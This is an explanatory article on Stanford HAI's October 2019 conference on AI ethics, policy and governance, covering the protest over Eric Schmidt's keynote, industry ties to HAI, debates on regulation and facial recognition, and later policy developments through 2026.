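# Stanford HAI's 2019 Conference on AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance

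## What was the conference, and why was its speaker list disputed?

The conference on AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance was a public meeting at Stanford University on 28 and 29 October 2019. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), launched seven months earlier, organised it so that academics, company executives, campaigners and officials could discuss how artificial intelligence affects society and how to govern it. More than 900 people attended, according to *Exploring the Human Side of Artificial Intelligence* (Parker, 2019), a report for Stanford's business school. About two months before the conference, a former Google researcher asked HAI to drop Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a keynote speaker. HAI refused, and the exchange grew into a wider argument about how close the institute was to the industry it meant to study.

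### The institute

In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), founders Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy date the idea for the institute to a conversation in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016. Li is a computer scientist known for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train and test image-recognition systems. Etchemendy, a philosopher, was then Stanford's provost, its chief academic officer. Li told him that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that very few were women or members of underrepresented groups. Etchemendy had spent years bringing technology into the humanities, and Li wanted to do the reverse. She then took a sabbatical at Google from January 2017 to September 2018, as chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. Etchemendy stepped down as provost in 2017 and agreed to direct the new institute with her.

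Stanford launched HAI on 18 March 2019 with 200 participating faculty from all seven of its schools and a plan to hire at least 20 more, Adams wrote in the university's announcement, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Li and Etchemendy set three principles for the work: to study AI's effects on people and steer its development accordingly, to build applications that extend human abilities instead of replacing people, and to pursue machine intelligence closer to human intelligence in its subtlety. The most important of their four practical goals, they said, was to host policy summits and forums for industry, government, academia and civil society. The October conference was an early attempt to do this. Adams also wrote that HAI was already working with firms in several industries, including finance and manufacturing, and hoped to make them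 its "advocates and partners".

### The programme

Two of HAI's associate directors hosted the conference together: Susan Athey, an economist at the business school, and Rob Reich, a political scientist. The main venue was the Traitel Building of the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre on the Stanford campus, and some sessions met elsewhere on campus. In Stanford HAI's *2019 Fall Conference* (2019), the event page, the organisers set out seven questions:

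- What frameworks are companies putting in place to deal with ethical problems?
- How do cultural and policy approaches to AI safety differ between countries?
- How are governments organising to use AI for the benefit of society?
- Which measurements do policymakers need in order to track and forecast AI?
- How will AI affect international security?
- How do AI and civil society affect each other?
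- How can societies keep new technologies from worsening racial inequity?

The table below lists the sessions that written accounts and video listings confirm. Most of the session titles come from *Stanford HAI 2019 Fall Conference* (Avelar, 2019), the blog notes of a visitor who came with an invited professor, and *Second day of HAI conference features discussion of AI, innovation, art* (2019), an article in the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily.

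| Day | Format | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Oct. | Plenary | Welcome | Fei-Fei Li, John Etchemendy |
| 28 Oct. | Plenary | AI and the Economy | Susan Athey, Erik Brynjolfsson |
| 28 Oct. | Plenary | Regulating Big Tech | Eric Schmidt, Marietje Schaake |
| 28 Oct. | Plenary | The Coded Gaze | Joy Buolamwini |
| 28 Oct. | Plenary | Conversation with Reid Hoffman and DJ Patil | Hoffman, Patil, Amy Zegart |
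| 28 Oct. | Breakout | Ethical Product Development | Not confirmed |
| 29 Oct. | Plenary | Keynote on AI and art | Stephanie Dinkins, Ge Wang |
| 29 Oct. | Plenary | Conversation with Michael Kratsios and Eileen Donahoe | Kratsios, Donahoe |
| 29 Oct. | Breakout | AI, Democracy and Elections | Not confirmed |
| 29 Oct. | Breakout | AI Safety | Not confirmed |
| 29 Oct. | Breakout | Race, Rights and Facial Recognition | Not confirmed |
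| 29 Oct. | Not confirmed | What Do We (Really) Want from AI? | Not confirmed |
| 29 Oct. | Not confirmed | Artificially Intelligent Associations: AI, Civil Society, and Human Rights | Not confirmed |
| Not confirmed | Not confirmed | AI Global Governance | Not confirmed |

The written record has few details about the smaller sessions, and little beyond a title for those without confirmed speakers. Stanford HAI published a fuller list of more than 80 participants but didn't say which sessions they joined. Most were academics. The list also included 16 members of CS+Social Good, a Stanford student group, along with civil-liberties lawyers, a deputy commissioner from New York City's human rights commission and a Pentagon technical director. About ten people were listed with a company or an investment firm.

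HAI filmed much of the event for its YouTube channel. One video covers the whole first day and runs eight hours and ten minutes. A mirror of the channel's listings, *Stanford HAI 2019 Fall Conference*, also lists separate videos of Buolamwini's keynote, the Kratsios conversation (just over an hour), the facial recognition session (nearly two hours) and the session on what people want from AI (one hour).

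The AI Index, a Stanford-based project that gathers data on AI's progress and effects, devoted a day to measurement, one of the seven topics. Its workshop at HAI on 30 October brought together more than 150 specialists. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) describes six problems drawn from the 40-odd presentations. The first was how to define AI, since any count of AI companies, workers or investment depends on the definition. The others were how to judge technical progress, use data on publications, and measure economic effects, social effects and the risks of systems already in use.

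Participants were wary of how the field judged its technical progress. Researchers mostly compared systems by their scores on public test datasets, and a system can score well by fitting the peculiarities of one dataset without getting much better at the task. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, pointed out that methods with high scores on narrow tasks often failed on examples altered slightly to cause errors. Athey, who opened the day, described a problem familiar to economists. Researchers can't wait ten years to learn whether a programme raised people's earnings, so they need short-term measures that predict the long-term result, but a badly chosen measure can improve while the long-term result gets worse. Two other speakers observed that ethics was missing from the main proceedings of AI conferences and confined to small workshops. The AI Index was partly funded by companies with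 a stake in how AI was measured, including Google, OpenAI and McKinsey, and one of its three authors, Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI.

### The letter against Schmidt

HAI had chosen Schmidt as a speaker well before anyone objected. It announced a "Conference on AI, People & Society" for 28 October in the printed programme for its March launch, Stanford HAI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Symposium*, and named three speakers: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the United States government; and Schmidt. By the autumn the conference had a new name and Schmidt was a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company. He was an industry veteran who also helped make public policy, overseeing two federal bodies that were about to publish recommendations on AI and defence.

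At the start of September 2019, Jack Poulson published an open letter asking HAI to rescind Schmidt's keynote. Poulson had taught mathematics at Stanford and worked as a research scientist at Google, but publicly resigned from Google in 2018 after reports that it was building a censored search engine for China. In the letter, quoted in Robertson's Verge report *Google employees and critics protest Eric Schmidt’s keynote at Stanford AI conference*, he wrote of "serious and credible inquiries into Mr. Schmidt's ethical conduct" and warned that keeping the keynote would call the institute's whole mission into question.

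The two central charges came from Poulson, who accused Schmidt of abetting the censorship of human rights information in China and of failing to hold a senior Google executive to account over sexual harassment claims that the letter described as verified, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI Conference draws criticism for inviting former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2019). The executive was Andy Rubin, who received $90 million from Google. VentureBeat, a technology news site, also reported a complaint about the removal of a Defense Department official who had questioned the choice of Schmidt and Amazon's Jeff Bezos for a Pentagon board. Schmidt had previously defended his record at Google, but he did not answer the student newspaper's request for comment.

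The reported numbers of signatories are all consistent with a total in the forties. Robertson and the student newspaper both gave more than 40. VentureBeat first reported fewer than 50, and its later article *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns against overregulation of AI* (2019) gave roughly 50. The counts of Google staff also vary, apparently because the reporters counted different people. Robertson found 20 signatories listed as current employees of Google or YouTube, while VentureBeat counted about a dozen engineers. Researchers from Georgetown and Harvard also signed, as did the co-founders of GreatFire.org, which opposes Chinese internet censorship. The protest was very small for a company of Google's size, though some signatories were criticising their employer's former chief by name.

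HAI declined, and its spokesperson told The Verge that withdrawing any speaker's invitation would be "anathema to the purpose of the conference, HAI and the university", which was to hold open debate on difficult questions. The institute also warned in a tweet of "damaging intellectual blindness". Reich answered Poulson in a personal letter, which Poulson published online. Reich explained that Schmidt would not give a keynote alone but would "engage in a dialogue" with Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who favoured stronger regulation of technology companies. He urged Poulson to come and challenge Schmidt, or anyone else, on the record.

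Poulson replied that he had never asked HAI to keep Schmidt away. He objected to the keynote billing because he thought it implied that Stanford endorsed Schmidt as an ethical leader and raised him above his academic critics. He proposed seating Schmidt at a roundtable, where critics could confront him as equals instead of "waiting in line to question a keynote speaker". Reich denied any endorsement and told the student newspaper that HAI was lending no more prestige to Schmidt than to Poulson. That comparison is hard to accept, because HAI had invited Poulson to attend but had advertised Schmidt as one of its main attractions, and a conference confers standing largely through such choices.

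The session went much as Reich had promised. Schmidt spoke first, Schaake followed with a talk that disagreed with him on regulation, and the two were on stage for more than an hour. Avelar thought it was more of a debate than a collaboration. At least one audience member put a proposal to Schmidt and got an answer. HAI had chosen Schaake, a politician, to oppose Schmidt on stage, while his critics at Google and in the universities could speak only from the audience microphone, the arrangement Poulson had complained about.

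A side dispute concerned whether the letter had changed the line-up. When Poulson published it, the "Upcoming Events" section of HAI's website named Schmidt, Schaake, Hoffman and Patil as keynote speakers. Three of the four came from the technology industry. HAI later added Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI systems, and the artist Stephanie Dinkins. Etchemendy told The Stanford Daily that HAI had invited both women before the letter and posted names only once speakers confirmed. His deputy director, Michael Sellitto, produced a copy of the separate conference page from 9 August that already named Buolamwini as a keynote speaker. The copy confirms Etchemendy's account of Buolamwini's invitation and does not contradict Poulson's screenshot, which showed a different page. Only Etchemendy's statement supports the claim about Dinkins,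 though nothing in the record contradicts it.

### Industry influence on HAI

Poulson called the new names a "marked improvement" but was more worried about the people who advised HAI. He told the student newspaper that Stanford was lending its standing as a public-interest institution to a forum "entirely controlled by Silicon Valley executives", which the public would then accept as impartial in debates about regulating their companies. Etchemendy answered that Poulson had offered "no concrete evidence" that HAI unfairly favoured the industry's point of view, either at the March launch or in the plans for October. He added that the aim was to give every relevant party a voice.

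The public record supports Poulson on the make-up of the advisory council. The list that Adams published at the launch showed 15 of the 17 members as affiliated with a company or an investment firm. Hoffman was the chairman and Schmidt was a member. Five members held or had held senior posts at Google or Alphabet. One of them, John Hennessy, was listed under Stanford University, where he had been president, but he also chaired Alphabet. Nobody on the list represented a civil-liberties group, a trade union or a government. However, "entirely controlled" goes further than the evidence, since the council's name suggests an advisory role and Stanford professors ran HAI and hosted the conference.

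Etchemendy's defence was also incomplete, because the complaint was about who held positions and he replied about what speakers had been allowed to argue. The launch symposium did include well-known critics of the industry, such as Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, but members of the advisory council moderated all three of its panel discussions. Two of the four keynote speakers first advertised for the October conference sat on the council, which HAI disclosed in its report on the event, *Stewarding AI in the Age of Big Tech* (2019). Schaake, who argued against Schmidt, was an HAI fellow. This shows that HAI drew many of its most prominent speakers from its own circle, the richest part of which was the technology industry, but not that anyone softened a question or dropped a critic.

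VentureBeat made a related complaint, describing HAI's launch roster as "devoid of race or gender diversity". That was an overstatement, because Li co-directed the institute and Crawford, Athey and the psychologist Alison Gopnik all spoke at the launch. The criticism was still embarrassing for HAI, because Li had conceived the institute partly to remedy the narrowness of her field.

The watchdog group Tech Transparency Project later reported financial ties too. According to its report *Working the Refs*, Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab at Stanford had received money from Google, Google's DeepMind division and Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's investment fund. Brynjolfsson was still at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he spoke in 2019, so the payments to his Stanford lab cannot explain why he was on the programme. They are relevant to Poulson's longer-term worry that scholars whom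 the public trusts to judge the industry would come to depend on it for funds.

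## Should governments regulate AI and the big technology companies?

Schmidt and Schaake both wanted limits on AI but disagreed about who should set them. Schmidt wanted governments and companies to agree on common norms and warned against new regulatory bodies. Schaake, who had helped pass the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, wanted binding rules soon and regulators strong enough to enforce them.

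### Schmidt's case for restraint

Schmidt began with medicine. According to Stanford HAI, he said that AI could help doctors detect lung and breast cancer early and predict heart attacks and strokes from scans of the retina. He expected such tools to save or help millions of people within five to ten years. The Stanford Daily's *HAI 2019 Fall Conference* (2019) adds the example of Google automatically captioning a billion YouTube videos in ten languages.

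If the benefits were that close, a rule that delayed them would lead to deaths. But the medical examples are weak evidence against regulation, because medicine was already one of the most closely regulated fields that used AI. Companies that sell diagnostic software in the United States generally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, and Schmidt was still optimistic about their progress.

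He also accepted that AI systems could be biased. "We know that data has bias," he said, and wanted both companies and governments to identify it and reduce its effects. This position treats bias as a fault that engineers can find and fix, and does not settle who should check a system when the company that built it reports nothing wrong.

An audience member proposed a new federal agency to critique the algorithms that private companies use. Schmidt replied that he would be careful about "any form of additional regulatory structure that's extralegal", VentureBeat reported. The word "extralegal" is puzzling, since an agency set up by Congress would have a basis in law. He probably meant that existing laws and courts should come first, but those are of limited use to someone who can't see how an algorithm reached its decision.

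Schmidt accepted some limits on technology. *Is it Time for Tech to Stop Moving Fast and Breaking Things?* (Perry, 2019) quotes him as saying that not everything possible "should be put into the wild in society" and that people should decide collectively how much risk to take. The written accounts don't record him naming a body that could make such a decision.

### Schaake's case for binding rules

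Schaake argued that too little regulation of technology had caused many current problems, including new monopolies, turmoil in journalism and the splintering of the internet. She warned that AI could speed up discrimination if governments failed to act. Stricter merger control might have kept some markets more competitive, but governments caused much of the splintering through regulation, by censoring and blocking foreign services.

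She had little patience with the claim that rules stifle innovation, which to her implied that innovation mattered more than democracy or the rule of law. That is a fair answer to people who want no rules at all, but it doesn't address the objection that a particular rule would cost a lot and provide little protection.

Companies had largely failed to regulate themselves, she said, and had lost the public's trust through data breaches, disinformation, careless data brokers and racially biased software. She wanted "more guarantees, institutions, and policies than stated good intentions". She made three more specific demands:

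- **Access to information.** Trade secrets should not shield companies from oversight for ever. Engineers were excited by algorithms that modified themselves and produced unpredictable results, but nobody can recognise an unintended result without knowing what the designers intended. A regulator therefore needs to know a system's purpose and have some access to its data and methods.
- **Impact assessments.** Researchers should study the likely harms of AI systematically while others develop it, so that knowledge of the harms keeps pace with the technology.
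- **Rights for citizens.** Policymakers should treat people as citizens, and not as users, consumers or products. A user can at best stop using a service, whereas a citizen has rights against a system that somebody else chose, and a vote on the rules.

Schaake also wanted a debate about which tasks should stay in public hands. Her examples were Facebook deciding who counted as a news source and Microsoft running the Pentagon's cloud computing.

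Reports disagree about who said during the session that "with great power should come great responsibility, or at least modesty". VentureBeat attributed the line to Schaake, while Perry attributed it to Schmidt, as the end of a passage mocking Facebook's habit of apologising after each scandal. Schaake is the more likely speaker, because the line fits the rest of her talk and Perry admitted to having "a bit of a brain fog" from a head cold and wildfire smoke.

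### Acting early or waiting

Etchemendy challenged Schaake from the audience. He said he had long opposed regulating a technology "before you understand it", and that good rules should prevent bad uses and allow good ones. But he conceded that governments would make some mistakes whether they acted too soon or waited.

Schaake answered that people kept telling her it was too early to regulate AI and too late to regulate online privacy or political advertising. If both were true, there would never be a right time. "Perhaps the timing is never perfect, but I would prefer to be proactive," she said. According to Avelar, she also defended the EU's precautionary principle, which lets authorities restrict a product when there is a plausible risk of serious harm, before scientists have settled the matter. She said that Americans ridiculed the principle as unscientific, but that it had protected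 people from unforeseen harm before.

Michael Kratsios, the US government's chief technology officer, took the opposite view the next day, saying he didn't think "we should be running to regulate anything". He said technologies "born free", like the internet, had flourished, while those "born in captivity", like self-driving cars, lagged behind. The comparison proves little, since the internet grew out of a research network that the US government paid for, and self-driving cars may have lagged because driving is hard to automate and mistakes can kill people.

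If early and late rules both contain mistakes, as Etchemendy's concession suggests, it matters which mistakes are easier to correct. A legislature can amend a clumsy law, though companies and officials may have dropped useful projects in the meantime. If it waits to regulate, it may have to take away a system that people have built their work or business around.

### San Francisco's ban on facial recognition

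In May 2019 San Francisco, 35 miles from the conference, became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ordinance also required departments to get approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, for other surveillance technology. Schaake praised the ban, along with California's Assembly Bill 5, which required gig-economy companies to give their workers labour protections. She noted that both measures came from places very close to where the companies developed their products.

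Etchemendy thought San Francisco's ban on facial recognition was too blunt because it ruled out beneficial uses. Reid Hoffman agreed later that day and gave the example of tracking down a bioterrorist in an airport. The ban would not have stopped a federal agency from doing that. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco* reported at the time that the ban didn't affect federal use at airports and ports, or any use by businesses and private individuals. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave a better example in the same article, saying that the software helps police find suspects and missing people faster and more cheaply.

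Castro also dismissed comparisons with China because the United States has strong constitutional protections. Matt Cagle, a civil-liberties lawyer who helped draft the ordinance, had made that comparison in Fortune (2019), saying China used the technology to "track and control populations".

The ban did turn out to be blunt, though in a way that neither Etchemendy nor Hoffman had mentioned. According to Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019), it had made city-issued iPhones illegal because they had face unlocking, even if the feature was switched off. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted eleven to none to fix this. Its *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) lets a department keep a device with built-in face recognition if it needs the device for other essential work, cannot delete the function and does not use it. The amendment also ruled out lawsuits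 over alleged violations that the city corrected within 30 days of receiving notice, but it did not address Castro's point about missing people.

San Francisco's experience was also evidence for acting early. Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) reported that in January 2019, as politicians were proposing the ban, the police began a 90-day trial of software that matched faces against mugshots. They dismantled its servers only when the ban took effect. If the supervisors had waited a few years, they might have had to take a working system away from the police.

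Enforcing the rules was a bigger problem than drafting them. The Washington Post found that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run face searches for them at least five times, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. The police later admitted to six cases and blamed two officers for most of them. According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*, the campaign group Secure Justice sued the city, alleging wider violations and that the police had withheld 42 required policies on surveillance equipment for four years. The group's director told 48 Hills, in *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*, that the case was still running in 2026.

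Voters and supervisors then loosened the ordinance. Proposition E passed in March 2024 with 54 per cent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. It lets the police use new surveillance technology for a year before they ask for approval, and it exempts their cameras and drones from the chapter of the San Francisco Administrative Code that contains the face recognition ban. The ban is still there, but Mission Local (2024) reported that the City Attorney's Office had warned that the measure would open a loophole in it.

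In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7–4 to audit surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Mission Local (2026) reported that the change was one line in a 362-page bill to tidy up the city's laws, and that the city attorney's staff had worked on the bill with a Stanford lab that used AI to find redundant provisions. The previous year's audit had suggested a need for closer oversight. It criticised law enforcement's ability to claim exemptions and noted that no city body was formally responsible for monitoring surveillance technology, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

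San Francisco's experience supports Schaake's view on timing, since the city corrected its main drafting error within seven months. But she had asked for stronger regulators as well as new rules, and the city mostly supplied the rules. Its experience also shows that an early law achieves little without someone to enforce it.

### Would data lose its value?

Critics worried that big technology companies were hard to challenge because they held the most data. Data improves an AI product, a better product attracts more users, and more users produce more data. Schmidt said the most interesting trend was towards algorithms that needed less data. Anyone who thought of data as the new oil might find it "less valuable over time", Stanford HAI reported him as saying. If so, newcomers could catch up without help from a regulator. This argument was convenient for Schmidt, an adviser to Alphabet, which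 state attorneys general were then investigating on antitrust grounds.

The most capable models, by contrast, now train on tens of trillions of tokens, or fragments of words, over more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report also describes worries that developers will run out of good human-written text, perhaps between 2026 and 2032. Such a shortage would tend to make that text more valuable. AI-generated text can speed up training when developers mix it with human writing, but there is no firm evidence that it can replace human writing in the first and largest stage of training.

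One result in the report partly supports Schmidt. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several tests although it is almost 90 times smaller. The report attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But because the comparison is of model size rather than the amount of training data, it is better evidence that good data helps than that models need little data.

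Schmidt was closer to the truth about newcomers, because private user data turned out to be less of a barrier than the critics had feared. OpenAI had no search engine or social network to supply it with data in 2019, yet it released 19 of the notable models of 2025, compared with Google's 12. Much of the text that language models learned from was on the public web, where any company could collect it.

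Computing power became the higher barrier. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 3,000-fold in five years. Most of the growth in computing used for notable models since 2010 came from higher spending, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Few organisations can afford to spend that much. In 2025, companies produced 87 notable models and universities produced one.

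Outsiders also find it harder to see what the companies are doing. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without the code used to train them, and several leading companies no longer disclose how much data they use. Schmidt had pointed to TensorFlow, a free software library from Google, as proof that Alphabet wanted to help others build AI. Free tools are useful, but they don't cover the cost of a data centre or show regulators what data a model was trained on.

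### Ethics inside companies

Hoffman and DJ Patil, who had worked together at LinkedIn, discussed what companies could do voluntarily. Hoffman is known for "blitzscaling", his term for growing a start-up very fast to gain an advantage over competitors. He argued that a company could do this responsibly if it planned for risk as deliberately as it planned for sales and engineering. That meant hiring people who understood risk and ethics, Parker reported. According to The Stanford Daily's report on the session, *HAI 2019 Fall Conference* (2019), Hoffman also distinguished the dangers a company must fix in advance from those it could fix afterwards. He did not think a company could aim for "a 0% chance of bad outcomes".

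The hard part is deciding which problems can wait until after launch. A company can fix a confusing menu later, but it can't recall leaked medical records. Because the company gains from launching early and other people may bear the harm, it has a reason to postpone too many fixes.

Their best example came from LinkedIn. A hedge fund wanted to buy access to the site's data because job changes can reveal how well employers are doing. Hoffman and Patil refused because the sale would not have benefited LinkedIn's members. Patil credited their shared grounding in philosophy and said that undergraduates whose core courses lacked ethics and the liberal arts were at a disadvantage.

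The episode shows that managers with good judgement can refuse a harmful deal the day it arrives, even one that no legislator has thought of. But the refusal didn't bind LinkedIn's competitors or its later managers, and members had no way to check the decision or appeal against it. The managers' test was also limited, because asking whether members would benefit protects only members. A person rejected by a bank's algorithm or misidentified by a police camera may never have used the product, which is why Schaake wanted to start from citizens.

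Patil wanted public rules for some things. Weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19, he called for treaties that would let countries share data on climate change and "the potential for pandemics". In health care, he wanted companies to move at "maximum warp speed" while keeping the necessary safeguards.

### What governments did next

In 2019 Schaake saw "clear momentum" between the EU and the United States towards closing the gaps in regulation. She hoped they would join Japan and India in defining a democratic model for governing AI. Avelar noticed that this list left out Latin America and Africa. A year later, Schaake and Rob Reich, the conference's co-host, made a similar case in *Election 2020* (Schaake and Reich, 2020). They called for an international alternative to government by companies and by authoritarian states, on the grounds that most users of the big American companies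 lived outside the United States.

That partnership didn't last, and by October 2025 Schaake was saying that the United States was "no longer participating" in efforts to govern AI. In Radsch and Schaake (2025), *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake*, she said technology companies were so deeply built into society that it no longer made sense to think of them as selling products, an argument she had set out in her book *The Tech Coup*. Europe now had the laws she had wanted, including the AI Act, but she worried that American pressure would stop it from enforcing them. She was encouraged that some American companies had signed up to the Act's code of practice because they wanted to do business in Europe.

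The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The earliest will apply just over eight years after Schaake told the Stanford audience that she would rather be proactive.

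The US government chose voluntary commitments, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, then agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside auditors improve on the self-regulation that Schaake criticised in 2019, because someone other than the company examines its work. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the government can do little if a company abandons a voluntary commitment.

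## How did speakers see China, military risk and more advanced AI?

Most of the speakers who discussed China wanted democracies to set the standards for AI. They disagreed about whether to do this by outcompeting China, cooperating with it or first changing how Western companies behaved. Military risk had its own breakout session. AGI received far less attention, and Eric Schmidt is the only speaker on record as raising it.

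### American leadership

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top adviser on technology and data, spoke on the second morning with Eileen Donahoe, the head of Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator. He explained how his office had turned Trump's general themes, such as American exceptionalism and putting American workers first, into a plan for technology, The Stanford Daily reported. The plan was for the United States to lead the world in AI, quantum computing and 5G mobile networks.

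Kratsios thought that the country with the most successful AI products would spread its ethics along with them, and that American companies therefore needed light regulation at home and close cooperation with Western allies. According to Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Creating a Single Vision for AI* (2019), he expected this approach to lead to "the values that we hold so dear" underpinning AI around the world. He accused unnamed adversaries of using AI to surveil their people and imprison minorities, and said this was why American leadership mattered.

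Products reflect some of their makers' choices, such as whether a phone encrypts messages by default. But the customer decides how to use a face-matching system, and a police state can misuse an American one as easily as a Chinese one. Selling abroad can also change how a company behaves. Google, for example, had reportedly worked on a censored search engine for China, the project that led Jack Poulson to resign.

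Kratsios conceded that China had made gains, but he expected the American system to stay ahead. He contrasted that system, in which the government paid for university research and companies turned the results into products, with the "centrally-planned industrial policy" of some adversaries. The difference was partly one of degree, since federal agencies also choose which research to fund and Kratsios had just named three technologies to favour.

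### The case for cooperation

Schmidt agreed with Kratsios about values, telling the audience that Western values "are the ones that should win". According to Avelar, he also said that China's surveillance system should not be people's first impression of AI. He still wanted to work with China's talented researchers rather than shut them out, and said there were areas of agreement even when "everyone hates each other".

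A person can hold both views, because scientists can share a method for reading medical scans without sharing a government's politics. But much AI research has several uses. A better method for recognising images can help a radiologist or the secret police, and the scientists who publish it can't control who uses it. No account of the talk records which kinds of research, if any, Schmidt would have kept from China.

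Reid Hoffman said that China expected future manufacturing jobs to be in AI-enabled factories and meant to get there first. He foresaw a possible tug of war between democratic and autocratic ways of using technology, but he thought cooperation would be more productive and urged countries to treat AI strategy as a "non-zero sum game", in which both sides can gain.

Hoffman's argument works better for some subjects than others. DJ Patil's proposed treaties on climate and pandemic data are a good example of mutual gain, since countries can share a warning about a new virus without making it less useful to any of them. The argument fits manufacturing less well, because two countries can both benefit from cheaper goods while competing for the same jobs. It fits military power even less well, since one side's advantage is often the other's weakness.

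Patil also thought the United States was partly to blame for its own worries. He argued that saying China was accelerating also meant saying "we're decelerating our investment". He wanted the United States to spend more on technological education, which it could do with or without China's cooperation.

### Schaake's objections to the race

Marietje Schaake asked why people expected so much good from AI if it favoured undemocratic states. A government that ignores human rights can collect data with few restrictions. If the data improves its AI, and the AI makes the government more powerful, the government can then collect even more. If Schmidt was right that algorithms would need less data, that would weaken the claim that collecting more data gives these governments better AI. It would not help the people under surveillance, because a government still needs data about them to watch them.

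She also accused Western companies of hypocrisy, saying it was "a little ironic" that companies warning against Chinese dominance were "sending data to Beijing themselves". The reports of her talk don't name the companies. Facebook had confirmed in 2018 that it gave Huawei and three other Chinese device makers access to some user data, but said the data stayed on people's phones. Avelar noted her view that European rules should protect people from governments as well as from companies.

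Schaake rejected the "race for dominance" as a reason to release everything that engineers could build. She said some results of machine learning were worrying enough that "pauses are justified". Perry attributed the remarks about limits and collective risk to Schmidt, but Stanford HAI attributes them to Schaake. She is the more likely speaker because they follow directly from her line about great power and responsibility. This removes the best evidence that Schmidt accepted such limits.

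Several speakers compared AI with nuclear weapons. The global treaty on those weapons took effect in 1970 without China, which joined in 1992, and that precedent is encouraging. However, AI models would be harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can measure, because anyone with a copy of a model can duplicate it.

Donahoe did not expect a treaty on AI "anytime soon". She suggested starting from commitments that most democracies had already made, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations' guiding principles for business. Governments would then not have to negotiate a new set of values. But China was a member of the UN Human Rights Council when it endorsed the guiding principles without a vote in 2011, so agreeing on a text was not enough.

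### Plans for a national AI policy

Six days before the conference, HAI's directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, called on the US government to spend at least $120 billion on AI over ten years. They described the country's lack of preparation as "a national emergency in the making" in Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* (2019). Their yearly budget had three parts:

- $7 billion for public research, including regional centres run with leading universities
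- $3 billion for education, twice what the government then spent each year on science and technology teaching in schools
- $2 billion for entrepreneurs, in fields such as farming, health care and clean energy

By comparison, the Trump administration planned to spend nearly $1 billion on non-defence AI research in 2020. Li and Etchemendy called this "encouraging, but not nearly enough", VentureBeat reported. They and Kratsios all supported public funding for university research and disagreed mainly about the amount. Stanford, where Li and Etchemendy directed an institute, could expect to receive some of the money they were asking for.

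The proposal included a National Research Cloud, which would give academics access to the large datasets and powerful computers needed to train AI. Li and Etchemendy worried that the giant companies that had these resources were rewarded for attracting clicks rather than for benefiting society. They later argued that the cloud would "democratize access to the essential tools of the trade".

The government took up the idea slowly and on a smaller scale. In June 2021 the White House and the National Science Foundation formed a 12-member task force, including Li, to plan a National AI Research Resource, according to Stanford HAI's *All Work Published on Privacy, Safety, Security*. In January 2023 the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. The foundation started a pilot a year later, with some of the computing donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, although Li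 and Etchemendy had wanted public research to depend less on the technology industry.

Companies still had over 1,000 times more computing power than universities and built models 50 times larger, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). No university could build a system to match the industry's best. A shared computer can still help academics test models or study their effects, which costs much less than training a model.

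Kratsios told the audience that the White House would publish a memo in the next month with principles for regulating AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, released a draft in January 2020 and the final version that November, two weeks after Trump lost the election. The memo placed no new duties on companies. In line with Kratsios's remarks at Stanford, it told agencies to weigh costs against benefits before regulating private companies' use of AI, and to avoid rules that needlessly held back innovation.

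Both plans included the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. These non-binding principles call for AI that respects human rights and is transparent, secure and accountable. Li and Etchemendy wanted the government to work with other countries to put them into practice. When the audience asked about civil liberties, Donahoe pointed out that the United States had signed the principles. Kratsios presented this as proof of a commitment to ethical AI alongside Western allies, and contrasted it with Trump's usual reluctance to enter multilateral agreements.

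American support for the OECD's AI principles was weak evidence of what the United States would do. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, had endorsed principles drawn from them, so a government that Kratsios accused of flagrant human rights abuses had accepted much the same text.

### Military risk

Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence agencies, led the breakout session on AI and geopolitics. Colin Kahl, who co-directed Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, worried that AI would increase economic tensions among the most powerful nations. Parker reported that he also thought it might change the military balance if some countries moved ahead quickly while others fell behind. A year later, at a Stanford HAI event for journalists, Kahl said that the United States, China and Russia were poised to build machine learning into their military and intelligence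 systems.

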